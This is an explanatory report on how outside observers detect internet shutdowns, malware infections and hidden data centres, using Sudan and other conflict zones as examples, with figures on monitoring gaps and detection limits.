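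Timing also helps distinguish deliberate shutdowns from other outages. Bischof and colleagues compared 182 government-ordered shutdowns with 729 other outages between 2018 and 2021. About 74 per cent of the shutdowns began exactly on the hour in local time, whereas the other outages were spread almost evenly across the hour. Two-thirds of the shutdowns started exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one, compared with 0.17 per cent of the other outages. A blackout that begins at 02:00 three nights in a row is therefore very likely to be deliberate.

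The timing can't show who gave the order, though. APNIC notes that IODA alone cannot determine why an outage happened, and its staff rely on journalists, activists and network operators to find out.

### Sudan, Afghanistan and Iran

These tools work best when a whole network or country disconnects suddenly. In April 2023 Cloudflare could time each major Sudanese provider's outage. Canar was almost completely offline for 83 hours, Sudatel for 40 and Zain for 10. Service returned as the two sides agreed a 72-hour ceasefire. The data also showed outages in neighbouring Chad, where some providers apparently reached the internet through Sudatel.

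During Sudan's countrywide blackout in February 2024, Cloudflare's data showed the disruption from 4:15 pm local time and IODA's from about 4:30 pm, Global Voices reported. The two providers that went offline had 53 and 21 per cent of the market, according to the Internet Society. Two telecoms sources told The EastAfrican that the RSF could switch the networks off without permanent damage (*RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say*). If so, there was probably nothing for a satellite to photograph, and the dispute over who was responsible had to rest on testimony.

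Afghanistan's shutdown on 29 September 2025 was even easier to see. *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) reports that the number of announced address blocks fell from 604 to 197 in 20 minutes and that traffic to Cloudflare dropped to zero. IODA's *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025) reports that probing fell below 5 per cent. The Taliban had cut fibre-optic service in as many as 15 provinces earlier that month, but those cuts appeared in the national data only as what Kentik, a network monitoring company, calls "subtle dips". They were clear only in the data for individual provinces. In Herat, for example, traffic fell by about half each night between 21:00 and 08:00.

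Iran cut off an estimated 92 million people from the internet on 8 January 2026 (Prakash, 2026, *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*). *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that traffic fell by nearly 90 per cent in half an hour that evening and was effectively zero by 18:45 UTC. Connectivity measured by probing dropped to about 3 per cent.

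During the January 2026 shutdown, Iran's state gateway company left nearly all of the country's main routes in place but discarded the traffic. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that about 98 per cent of the routed address space remained. Anyone who watched only the routing data could have concluded that Iran was online.

The end of that shutdown is also hard to date. Use of Google services began to recover on 18 January, stray traffic on 24 January and responses to probing on 27 January, according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*. Even then, people could reach only approved services.

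After a second shutdown, from 1 March to 26 May, one measure erred in the opposite direction by greatly overcounting devices. The scanning company Censys normally found about 935,000 devices in Iran, but it found about 3.3 million once service returned. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, sent test messages to every address in 20 affected blocks of 256 and received replies even from addresses that cannot belong to a device. Equipment at Iran's gateway was generating the replies, so most of the apparent recovery was false.

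### The missed shutdowns

In *Gaps in the Record* (2026), Cheek, Bischof and colleagues, several of whom work on IODA, checked IODA's event list against a list of government-ordered shutdowns kept by the digital-rights group Access Now. They included only national shutdowns of the whole network and counted a country as matched if IODA had recorded at least one of its shutdowns that year.

| Year | Share of listed countries that IODA matched | Number matched |
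|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38.1% | 8 of 21 |
| 2019 | 60.0% | 15 of 25 |
| 2020 | 56.0% | 14 of 25 |
| 2021 | 60.0% | 18 of 30 |
| 2022 | 26.1% | 6 of 23 |
| 2023 | 19.2% | 5 of 26 |
| 2024 | 20.6% | 7 of 34 |

Almost all of the fall came between 2021 and 2022. But when the researchers counted individual events and included local shutdowns, the share that IODA had matched rose from 13.3 per cent in 2021 to 33.9 per cent in 2024. India and Iran accounted for more than 80 per cent of the matched local and regional events, so the improvement was little help to anyone monitoring Sudan.

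Since 2022, IODA had no record of 73 national shutdowns on Access Now's list. Palestine had 12 of them, Ukraine 8, Myanmar 6 and Sudan 5, and Access Now linked the shutdowns in all four to armed conflict. (The paper's country counts add up to 77, so at least one is slightly off.)

Access Now's list is an imperfect benchmark. It is meant to cover intentional disruptions, but it includes the Palestinian and Ukrainian cases, which Access Now attributes to the destruction of power and communications infrastructure and other researchers might class as war damage. If Access Now has become more willing to include such cases, that change explains some of the decline in IODA's match rate. But people in those places were still offline, and IODA's list is supposed to include large outages whatever their cause.

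### Why war defeats the alarms

IODA raises an alarm when connectivity drops suddenly from a steady baseline, but in wartime there is often no sudden drop and no steady baseline. In Ukraine on 28 November 2024, the probing signal fell from 100 to about 90 per cent and stayed there for days. The drop is visible on the graph, but the signal stayed well above the 80 per cent threshold for an alarm.

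In one of the Sudanese cases, probing fell from 90 to 40 per cent over six days. If probing had been steady at 90 per cent beforehand and then fell at an even rate, the published threshold would trigger an alarm after a little over two days, when probing dropped below 72 per cent. But the threshold moves with the seven-day median, which would soon start falling too. After just over eight days, the median would be 50 per cent and the threshold 40 per cent, so the alarm would stop although nothing had been repaired. If the same decline took a month, the alarm would never sound.

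The end of an outage can also be hard to date. When a government ends a shutdown, the signals usually recover at once, which confirms that there was a distinct event and shows when it ended. Cheek and colleagues found that connectivity in the conflict cases returned gradually. Sudan's February 2024 blackout lasted nearly ten days, and Access Now describes weeks of further disruption before service approached normal. Staff who have to record when an outage started and ended can reasonably disagree about both.

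Comparing each hour with the same hour on previous days would help with signals that have a daily rhythm, such as Google traffic. But about 40 per cent of national shutdowns recur roughly every 24 hours, so the program might treat yesterday's blackout as normal and miss today's.

### Invisible events and unrecorded ones

Some of the 73 events barely showed up in IODA's own three signals. Twelve involved particular providers. In Senegal in July 2023, traffic dropped to nearly zero on two networks but stayed normal on the country's largest network. IODA detected only 10 or 11 active address blocks on one of the affected networks, compared with about 540 on the largest, so the national count hardly changed. Cloudflare's data for individual providers showed the cut clearly.

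Mobile networks are a wider weakness, because phones typically don't respond to pings and many share one public address. IODA's algorithms missed Pakistan's mobile shutdown on election day in 2024 for this reason. This weakness matters especially in Sudan, where Cloudflare found that mobile devices produced 88 per cent of traffic in late April 2023.

In other cases only the traffic counts changed. Over several days in June 2022, Google searches from Sudan stopped abruptly for about two hours a day, and web requests to Cloudflare fell at the same time, but routing and probing results barely changed. Cheek and colleagues could not tell whether the authorities had cut all connections in a way that IODA's signals miss or had blocked many services.

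Staff left a few events off the list even though the instruments had detected them. In Iran and Sierra Leone, several signals dropped and triggered alerts, but nobody recorded the event. Access Now cited IODA's own data as a source for more than 20 per cent of the missing events, or at least 15 of them. More staff time would recover cases like these, whereas detecting the provider cuts and blocked services requires other data. Since the paper doesn't sort all 73 events into these two groups, the decline in the match rate doesn't establish an equal decline in what IODA can detect.

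### A smaller telescope

The telescope has become much less useful since 2021. The table below gives the share of recorded events in which each signal visibly dropped.

| Signal | Shutdowns, 2018–2021 | Shutdowns, 2022–2024 | Other outages, 2018–2021 | Other outages, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active probing | 98.4% | 94.3% | 97.7% | 92.8% |
| Routing | 99.5% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Telescope | 96.2% | 53.9% | 65.4% | 15.6% |

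IODA switched telescopes in January 2022. CAIDA describes the old one, in San Diego, as an unused block that would hold about 16.8 million addresses. The new one, run by the Michigan network organisation Merit, covers about 500,000. Suppose an infected computer sends 1,000 messages to random addresses. The chance that at least one of them reaches a telescope is

1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰,

where *f* is the telescope's share of the 4.3 billion possible addresses. That gives 98 per cent for the old telescope and 11 per cent for the new one. A country with few infected machines could almost disappear from the new telescope's data even while it is online, and then a shutdown has little left to remove.

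Cheek and colleagues say the decline may reflect both the move and changes in how governments shut down networks, and they leave the question to later work. The figures for other outages point mainly to the move, because the telescope's record got worse by an even larger proportion for outages that governments don't control, such as those caused by storms or software faults.

### Satellite dishes

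A SpaceX Starlink terminal connects to a satellite, which normally relays the traffic to a ground station. The traffic then enters the internet through SpaceX's network. A terminal in Darfur therefore adds nothing to the routes or responses of Sudanese providers, and IODA can show a district as offline while people there are making video calls. Aceto and colleagues call satellite links "virtually invisible" to the monitoring tools they reviewed. They cite an estimate that activists had smuggled about 50,000 terminals into Iran since 2022.

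There is no such estimate for Sudan, although the dishes have been common there since the first year of the war. The telecom regulator banned unauthorised imports in late 2023, according to Global Voices' *Internet shutdowns in Sudan allow the bypass of regulations* (2024), but traders kept importing the dishes. Dabanga's *Satellite internet surges in Sudan* names Nyala, the capital of South Darfur, as the hub. Geeska reports black-market prices of around $2,500, about five times the official price, and an RSF tax of $500 a year on each device in several areas.

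The RSF also sold access by the hour. An editor told the press freedom group CPJ (2024) that an hour could cost 3,500 Sudanese pounds, or about $6. In one village south-east of Khartoum, fighters set up a dish in the square every morning and left with the money in the evening, according to GPS Daily's *Smuggled Starlink dishes throw lifeline to some in war torn Sudan*. Despite the ban, the army offered free Starlink connections in parts of Omdurman (Global Voices' *Starlink in Sudan* (2024)).

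These accounts from residents, traders and journalists agree well enough to establish that use was widespread, but they don't include a count of dishes. Even a count would reveal little about how many people were online, since one dish can serve a whole café. Outside observers also don't know where each active terminal is, though SpaceX presumably does.

Africa Intelligence's *Starlink proves to be double-edged sword for Hemeti* (2026) reports that the RSF's leader, Dagalo, got around the army's telecoms blockade by using Starlink terminals to run his force's operations. An outage map of western Sudan shows only where the ordinary providers have failed, so the areas it marks as offline may include RSF command posts with good connections.

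### Reachability and use

A response to a ping shows only that a device at that address is switched on and connected. A shop's router and a rack of servers would give the same response. IODA also raises alarms only when connectivity falls. If someone connected new computers in Khartoum, the count of active blocks would rise slightly or not at all, which would not trigger an alarm.

Cloudflare can see a little of what people do online. In April 2023 its DNS resolver received fewer lookups from Sudan for the messaging app WhatsApp and more for its rival Signal. Cloudflare also estimates whether a person or an automated program sent each web request. In the first days of January 2026, before Iran's full shutdown, Iranian requests that it classed as human fell to about 35 per cent of their peak, while the automated share rose. Aceto and colleagues suggest that slow, unreliable connections had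 made people give up, while programs kept trying.

A high share of automated traffic is weak evidence of anything unusual, because search engine crawlers, software updates and monitoring tools all send automated requests. Cloudflare sees only the traffic that reaches its own services, so its counts would not include a program in Sudan exchanging encrypted data with a server that doesn't use Cloudflare. A network operator who saw the connection would learn the two addresses and the amount of data, but not what the program was doing.

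## Malware telemetry and foreign cyber response teams

Malware often reveals more about a computer than a reply to a ping does, because most malware contacts a server to receive instructions or deliver stolen data. Security companies and non-profits can sometimes identify a particular malicious program on a computer in Khartoum by watching for this traffic, without asking anyone there. They usually need local help to find out how an intruder got in.

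### How outsiders find infected machines

Security software is probably the largest source. An antivirus program checks files and behaviour for signs of malware and sends its maker telemetry, typically a code that identifies the file, what the file did and roughly where the machine is. This can reveal malware that never uses the internet, and analysts often discover new malware this way, but each company receives data only from its own customers.

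Sinkholes receive connections from infected machines whether or not those machines have antivirus software. Defenders also set up decoys, or honeypots, which are computers made to look badly protected in order to record whoever attacks them. Shadowserver, a non-profit that sends out free security warnings, runs a network of about 2,700 decoys, according to its report on West Africa, *ECOWAS Region* (2026).

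Shadowserver also scans the internet every day. It sends messages to public addresses and examines the replies, which often show a device's maker and model and whether it has a known flaw. A scan can also recognise programs that some intruders leave behind. It normally can't reach a laptop behind a home router.

Scans count the tools that are visible, while decoys count only those that contact them, so the two can give very different numbers. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* (2026) includes a report that scans found about 4,200 exposed installations of AI hacking tools on 23 November 2026, while the decoys had recorded traffic from just over 80 such addresses in two weeks.

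Police sometimes seize the criminals' records too. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026) describes a database of more than 525,000 infections by a password-stealing program called Rhadamanthys, across 226 countries and territories. A seized database includes victims who had no security software, but it covers only one operation and becomes available only after the passwords have been stolen.

All of these sources except security software identify a machine mainly by its internet address, which is weak evidence of who is using it. A botnet is a group of infected machines under one controller, and criminals rent out many botnets as relays. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* (2026) lists Dysphoria, a botnet of about 296,000 hijacked routers, cameras and similar devices that its operators increasingly use this way. An attack from a Sudanese address may therefore come from someone in another country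 who is using a hijacked router in Omdurman.

### From a seized domain to a notice

Defenders usually turn an infected machine's call into a warning in six steps:

1. Analysis. Researchers run a captured copy of the malware on an isolated computer and learn which domain names it contacts.
2. Seizure. A court orders the transfer of a domain, or the researchers register one that the criminals have not bought yet. US authorities seized domains in November 2026 to disrupt malware called Gootloader.
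3. Redirection. The new holder points the domain at a sinkhole. The next time an infected machine looks up the name, it contacts the sinkhole instead of the criminals.
4. Logging. The sinkhole records the time, the machine's address and the kind of malware.
5. Sorting. Software works out which network and country the address belongs to.
6. Notice. Shadowserver sends the entry to the network's owner, if the owner subscribes, and to the national CERT.

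The owner then has to find the machine. If 500 office computers share one public address, the address alone doesn't identify the machine, but the office's router may have logged which computer made a connection at the reported time. Senki's *PlugX Infections*, a guide for network operators, explains that sinkhole reports include detailed timestamps for this purpose. The search fails if the router kept no logs or its clock was wrong.

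In the second step, researchers may have to register a domain name before the malware's controllers do. Torpig, malware that stole bank passwords, calculated a new domain name each week from the date. In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) worked out the formula and found that the controllers were not registering the names far in advance. The researchers bought the names for the three weeks from 25 January 2009 and received the botnet's traffic for ten days, until the controllers sent out a new version with a different formula.

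That approach is cheap only if the malware uses few domain names. Another program, Conficker, generated 50,000 a day, and buying them all would have cost at least $91 million a year. Defenders need courts or registrars to block names on that scale.

Some botnets have no central domain to seize because the infected computers communicate with one another. Sality, which US authorities and their partners disrupted in August 2026, worked this way. To sinkhole such a network, defenders have to make the infected computers accept the sinkhole as a peer.

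### Why counts mislead

Torpig is unusually good for testing how to count infections because each infected machine sent an identifier based on its hard disk. Some machines shared an identifier, so Stone-Gross and colleagues also used the operating system, language settings and malware version to tell them apart. They then removed 114 machines that seemed to belong to other researchers or curious visitors. This left 182,800 infected machines, which had contacted the sinkhole from 1,247,642 internet addresses.

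| Country | Addresses | Infected machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.7 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.8 |

Counting IP addresses would have ranked Italy first and the United States third, although the United States had the most infected machines. The rankings differed because internet providers assign addresses to customers temporarily, and some change them very often. One machine used 694 addresses in ten days.

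Counting addresses can also understate the number of infected machines, because machines behind most home and office routers share an address. In one part of the Torpig data, 9,336 infected machines used 2,753 addresses, an average of 3.4 machines per address.

If *A* is the number of addresses, *c* is how many addresses each machine uses and *s* is how many infected machines share each address, the number of machines is roughly

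*M* = *A* × *s* / *c*.

Suppose a sinkhole logs 1,000 Sudanese addresses in ten days. If infected machines changed address as often as Germany's did and never shared one, there would be about 75 of them. If addresses never changed and 3.4 machines shared each one, there would be about 3,400. There seems to be no good estimate of how often addresses change in Sudan or how many machines share each one. Even 3,400 might be too low, since so much Sudanese traffic comes from phones that share addresses.

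Counting over a shorter period reduces the first error. Torpig contacted its server every 20 minutes, and the numbers of addresses and machines differed by only 1.3 per cent over an hour but by 36.5 per cent over a day. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a Dutch clearing house for infection reports, cites earlier research in which the problem began only after 24 hours, so the safe period evidently depends on the malware and the internet providers. The study also warns that short periods can badly undercount infections. In a town with four hours of electricity a day, most infected computers would be off in any given hour.

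Over longer periods, address totals become almost meaningless as a measure of how many machines are infected. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) recorded 919,518 addresses over eight months from Mozi, a botnet of hijacked household devices that averaged only about 17,000 machines a day. Counting identifiers instead of addresses can also inflate the total. In Hajime, a similar botnet, a device's identifier changed when it restarted, and the researchers logged 2.1 million identifiers from about 14,000 machines a day.

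Senki reports that French authorities described PlugX, a spying program that spreads on USB sticks, as having several million victims worldwide. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), a presentation by the two researchers who ran the sinkhole, called it "essentially a small botnet", with 2.5 million addresses over six months but only 90,000 to 100,000 a day.

A sudden fall in Sudan's malware infection count would more likely reflect a power or network failure than a real drop in infections, so an analyst would need to check it against outage data.

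### Where the sensors are

Security companies know little about machines that don't run their products. Few households or small offices in Sudan can afford a subscription. Microsoft includes antivirus software in Windows at no extra charge, but people who install pirated copies of Windows often switch off updates and security features to keep those copies working. BSA, a trade group for software companies, estimated that 90 per cent of the software installed in Libya in 2017 was unlicensed, compared with 15 per cent in the United States. BSA has an interest in reporting high figures, but a gap that wide is probably real.

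Sanctions have probably reduced coverage further. For two decades, until October 2017, American companies needed permission to sell most software in Sudan. Such restrictions can also disrupt the sharing of warnings. In 2019 FIRST, a worldwide association of incident response teams, suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of US export controls.

Some malware telemetry does come from Yemen. The Russian security company Kaspersky ranks countries by the share of its users whose computers encountered malware, and leaves out countries where it has fewer than 10,000 users. Yemen has often been near the top, so Kaspersky must have had at least 10,000 users there. The ranking is poor evidence of how many Yemeni computers are infected, because people who install antivirus software are not typical, and the ranking includes malware that the software blocked before it could infect the computer.

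Low coverage matters much less for common malware than for rare malware. If a share *k* of a country's computers report to some security company and malware infects *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one infected computer reports is

1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ.

The coverage rates below are invented.

| Infected computers | Chance of a report, 40% coverage | Chance of a report, 1% coverage |
|---|---|---|
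| 5 | 92% | 5% |
| 20 | more than 99% | 18% |
| 500 | more than 99% | 99% |

A worm that infects hundreds of machines would be noticed almost anywhere. Spyware on five computers in a ministry would probably be noticed in the first country but not in the second. Both columns are optimistic because they assume that the security software detects the malware and that protected computers are as likely to be infected as others.

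Nobody has published a good measurement of how many computers in Sudan, Yemen, Libya or Somalia report to a security company, so nobody can reliably say how much worse their coverage is than, for example, Germany's. The closest figures, from Shadowserver (2025), are for whole continents and measure something different, the share of internet addresses whose network owners receive Shadowserver's warnings directly.

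| Continent, end of 2024 | By the network that announces the address | By the address's estimated location |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44% | 77% |
| Europe | 63% | 60% |
| North America | 59% | 67% |

Africa is well behind on the first measure, although its share rose from 7 to 41 per cent in the two years to the end of 2023, probably because a few large telecoms companies subscribed. It is ahead on the second. Neither measure shows whether anyone reads the warnings, and the average for Africa includes South Africa and Egypt as well as Sudan.

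Sinkholes and scans cover countries more evenly than security software does, because they don't depend on what the victim has installed. But someone has to capture and analyse the malware before defenders can build a sinkhole for it, and analysts are more likely to find it first in places with many sensors. A program used only in Darfur could run for years without anyone building a sinkhole for it.

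### A warning with nobody to answer it

At the end of 2024, Shadowserver was sending daily reports to 201 national teams responsible for 175 countries, and to more than 9,000 other organisations. The UN has 193 members, so at least 18 of them had no national team receiving the reports. In West Africa, two of the 12 countries in the regional bloc ECOWAS have no defined national team, and seven of the other ten subscribe to the reports.

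Some warnings go only to national CERTs. In March 2026, after police and companies disrupted Tycoon 2FA, a service for stealing passwords, Shadowserver sent a special report on the service's domains only to those teams. Network owners in a country without a national CERT would have had to learn about the domains from another source.

Machines can stay infected even when a country's team is on the list. In late 2023 intruders installed a hidden program called Bad Candy on thousands of Cisco network devices worldwide. Shadowserver's scans for its West African report found just under 500 affected devices, most of them in Côte d'Ivoire, where the national team subscribes. Australia's government cyber agency sent notices in batches to device owners, or to their service providers when it couldn't identify the owner, and saw the number of infected devices fall over several months.

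Sudan has a national CERT that can receive a warning about an infected computer in Nyala, but the CERT is on the army's side of the war and Nyala is the RSF's main city. The CERT could write to the internet provider, which might have no staff left in the city, or to the computer's owner, who might have fled. Shadowserver could also warn the owner directly, but only if the owner had subscribed. If no warning got through, the sinkhole would keep recording the same infected computer every day without anyone acting on it.

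An outsider might be able to clean the computer remotely, though this is legally difficult. PlugX had a command that made it delete itself, and researchers at Sekoia, a French security company, could have sent it to every infected machine that contacted them. They were reluctant to alter strangers' computers, so they offered each country's police or CERT a website where it could choose which of the country's networks to clean.

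Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries requested the sinkhole's logs, 22 were interested in cleaning infected machines, and ten cleaned them. The sinkhole had received connections from more than 170 countries. The campaign sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses, nearly 11 per address, perhaps because several machines shared an address or infected USB sticks kept reinfecting clean ones.

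Police sometimes act without asking each country for permission. In August 2023 the FBI deleted the Qakbot malware from infected computers under a US court order. A US court's authority over a computer in Sudan is much less clear, and a mistake could shut down a hospital that has nobody to repair the damage.

Leaving machines infected is risky even when their original controllers have gone. In September 2023, Sekoia paid $7 to rent PlugX's control address, which the previous user had given up. Anyone else could have rented it and started sending commands to tens of thousands of computers. If a sinkhole's operator stops paying for a domain, somebody else may be able to register it and take over every machine that still connects to it.

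### Teams that work inside the network

A sinkhole can show that a machine is infected, but not how the intruder got in, what they took, or whether other machines have malware that nobody has analysed. Investigators need access to the victim's network to find that out.

In a hunt-forward mission, US Cyber Command sends specialists to another country at its government's invitation to search networks for intruders alongside local staff. The Americans learn which tools their adversaries use and often publish samples of the malware so that security companies can detect it elsewhere. The command reports more than a hundred deployments to over 30 countries, including more than two dozen in 2025. MeriTalk's *CYBERCOM working 25 hunt forward missions this year* (2024) names Lithuania, Albania, Latvia, Canada and Zambia among the hosts. Some governments might reasonably refuse, since the visitors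 are members of a foreign military and may see sensitive files.

The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams are smaller and draw their members from several countries. They belong to PESCO, a framework for defence cooperation between EU states. PESCO's *Cyber Rapid Response Teams and Mutual Assistance in Cyber Security* (2025) explains that countries pool their experts for 12 months at a time, and that the teams can help partner countries as well as EU members. A typical team has 8 to 12 experts, according to the European Defence Agency's *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation* (2022). It also announced the teams' first formal activation, at Ukraine's request, in the week of Russia's full-scale invasion.

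Security companies do much of this work for paying clients. The EU also keeps a reserve of private responders it can send after a major incident. European Pravda's *Ukraine joins EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2026) reports that Ukraine gained access to the reserve in June 2026 and that Moldova already had access.

FIRST helps member teams quickly find trusted contacts in other countries, but it does not send investigators. Existing members must sponsor new ones, which helps keep out impostors but makes it harder for a new or isolated team to join.

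### Albania, Costa Rica and Armenia

On 15 July 2022 hackers encrypted and wiped Albanian government computers, and many online public services stopped working. The government asked Microsoft's response team to lead the investigation, and the FBI helped. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA later reported that hackers working for the Iranian state had entered about 14 months before the attack, through an unpatched flaw in a document-sharing server, and had also copied officials' email. Iran denied involvement, and Albania cut diplomatic relations with it that September. US Cyber Command then sent a hunt-forward team to look for further traces of the hackers.

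The intruders in Costa Rica stayed for a much shorter time. A criminal gang called Conti entered the finance ministry's network on 11 April 2022 with stolen login details, according to the security company AdvIntel, and copied more than 600 gigabytes of data. Within about a week, the gang had encrypted files, forcing the ministry to shut down its tax and customs systems. The government refused to pay a ransom and accepted help from Microsoft, the United States, Spain and Israel. Spain supplied software to stop the ransomware from spreading. On 8 May the new president declared a national emergency, and at the end of the month another gang's ransomware hit the public health service.

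In a newer mission, which took place before any known attack, an EU team helped Armenia during its June 2026 parliamentary election at the request of the country's Information Security Agency. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team concludes deployment* (2026) describes experts from eight countries who first familiarised themselves with the government's systems, then worked on its networks with Armenian staff and monitored security during the vote. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence describes a similar mission to Moldova, requested by that country's cyber security service, during the 2024 presidential election.

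| | Albania, 2022 | Costa Rica, 2022 | Armenia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invited help | The government | The government | The Information Security Agency |
| Who helped | Microsoft, the FBI, then US Cyber Command | Microsoft, the United States, Spain, Israel | An EU team from eight countries |
| Time inside before the attack | About 14 months | About a week | No intruder reported |
| Main findings | An unpatched server, stolen email, software for encrypting and wiping files | Stolen login details, copied data, ransomware | None announced |

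The lengths of stay probably differ because spies benefit from staying hidden, while a gang that wants a ransom has to announce itself. In both 2022 cases, the victims learned of the intrusion when their computers stopped working, if not earlier. Albania had a functioning government and NATO allies, yet the hackers apparently went unnoticed for more than a year, until they started destroying files. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how long an intruder who never damaged anything could stay.

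The lack of announced findings in Armenia may mean that the team found nothing, or that it found something the government preferred to keep secret.

### What a team needs from its host

In all three countries a recognised government could invite the investigators and order its own staff to cooperate. Sudan has two rival administrations, one under the army and one that the RSF set up in Nyala. The army's government could invite a foreign team to Khartoum but could not give it access to a server in Nyala. A foreign government that accepted an RSF invitation would appear to recognise the RSF's administration. Companies would hesitate too, because the United States sanctioned the leaders of both sides in January 2025.

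Foreign response teams can do much of their work from another country, so travel is a smaller obstacle than it seems. US Cyber Command had a team in Ukraine in the weeks before the 2022 invasion and continued to help remotely after the team left. But someone on site has to connect equipment, provide passwords and explain which machines matter. Ukraine's cyber agencies were still working and could do this. In Sudan, the person who knew how a ministry's network was set up may have moved to Cairo or died.

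Investigators also need logs, which are a network's records of who connected, when and from where. Many organisations delete them after a few months to save space. If Albania's investigators had found only 90 days of logs, they would have had none from the intruders' first 11 months and could easily have dated the break-in to the spring of 2022. In Khartoum, power cuts stopped servers from recording, and people stole or burned some of the equipment that held older logs. The RSF captured the tower that housed the government's data centre, which may have made many of those logs permanently inaccessible.

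A foreign team could still examine a surviving computer in Sudan. The team might find malware on the disk and recognise it from an earlier case. Without logs, though, it would struggle to work out when the intruder arrived, which other machines the intruder had used or whether the intruder had left.

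## Finding hidden data centres and cryptocurrency mines

Sinkholes and scans find computers through their network traffic. A computer that sends no suspicious traffic still uses electricity and gives off heat, and thousands of them need transformers and cooling equipment large enough to photograph from orbit. Researchers who study possible AI treaties have estimated how small a data centre would have to be to escape notice. Police in several countries have also spent years looking for illegal cryptocurrency mines, which are buildings full of computers that earn digital coins by doing calculations.

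### What large computing gives away

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. A 10-megawatt (MW) data centre gives off as much heat as 5,000 large room heaters running day and night.

The research institute Epoch AI maps the world's AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. These features vary between countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that substations in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors, where a satellite can't see them.

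A data centre is easiest to observe during construction, because its exterior changes very little once it is running. In October 2024 a company announced a 100 MW data centre in the emirate of Ajman, and a free satellite image from the day before already showed the outline of the site. The following April the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

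A data centre's electricity demand also stays high and nearly flat overnight, when an office uses much less power. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have the same pattern, so a utility that notices a flat load still has to find out what is causing it.

Someone also has to deliver the equipment. A large site needs transformers, chillers and many truckloads of servers, but a hundred top-end AI chips fit in 13 servers that together weigh less than two tonnes.

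### Estimating power from cooling units

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power by counting its cooling units. Its analysts identify the type of unit, count the fans and measure them, and use specifications for hundreds of products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate

computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW.

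Most estimates are less exact. Based on product specifications, the real capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, but Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The analysts adjusted the model to fit some of the sites they used to check it, so errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

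The method fails when the cooling equipment isn't visible. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Even a good power estimate doesn't show who is using the chips or what for.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that it has located 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The figure was 15 per cent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The project concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden. Its database covers 96 sites with an average computing power of 157 MW.

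The 46 per cent also does not measure how well satellites find secret sites, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report or a permit before looking for it in images. For example, its analysts read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched the county, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A secret operator in Sudan would not announce its site, and there may be no office left to issue a permit. The Federation of American Scientists study, by a trained imagery analyst, concludes that optical images are poorly suited to finding data centres without a prior lead.

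### How small a site can escape notice

Researchers usually measure computing in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is hardware that performs as well as one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Each needs about 1 kilowatt (kW) of power, including cooling and other equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the equipment that sites of different sizes would need with the equipment on ordinary buildings.

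| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Shops and offices |

The 10,000-chip site stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. There are millions of these smaller buildings, so tens of thousands of them have cooling towers, and an analyst who flagged them all would raise many false alarms. Sudan has far fewer such buildings, which should make the search easier.

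Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

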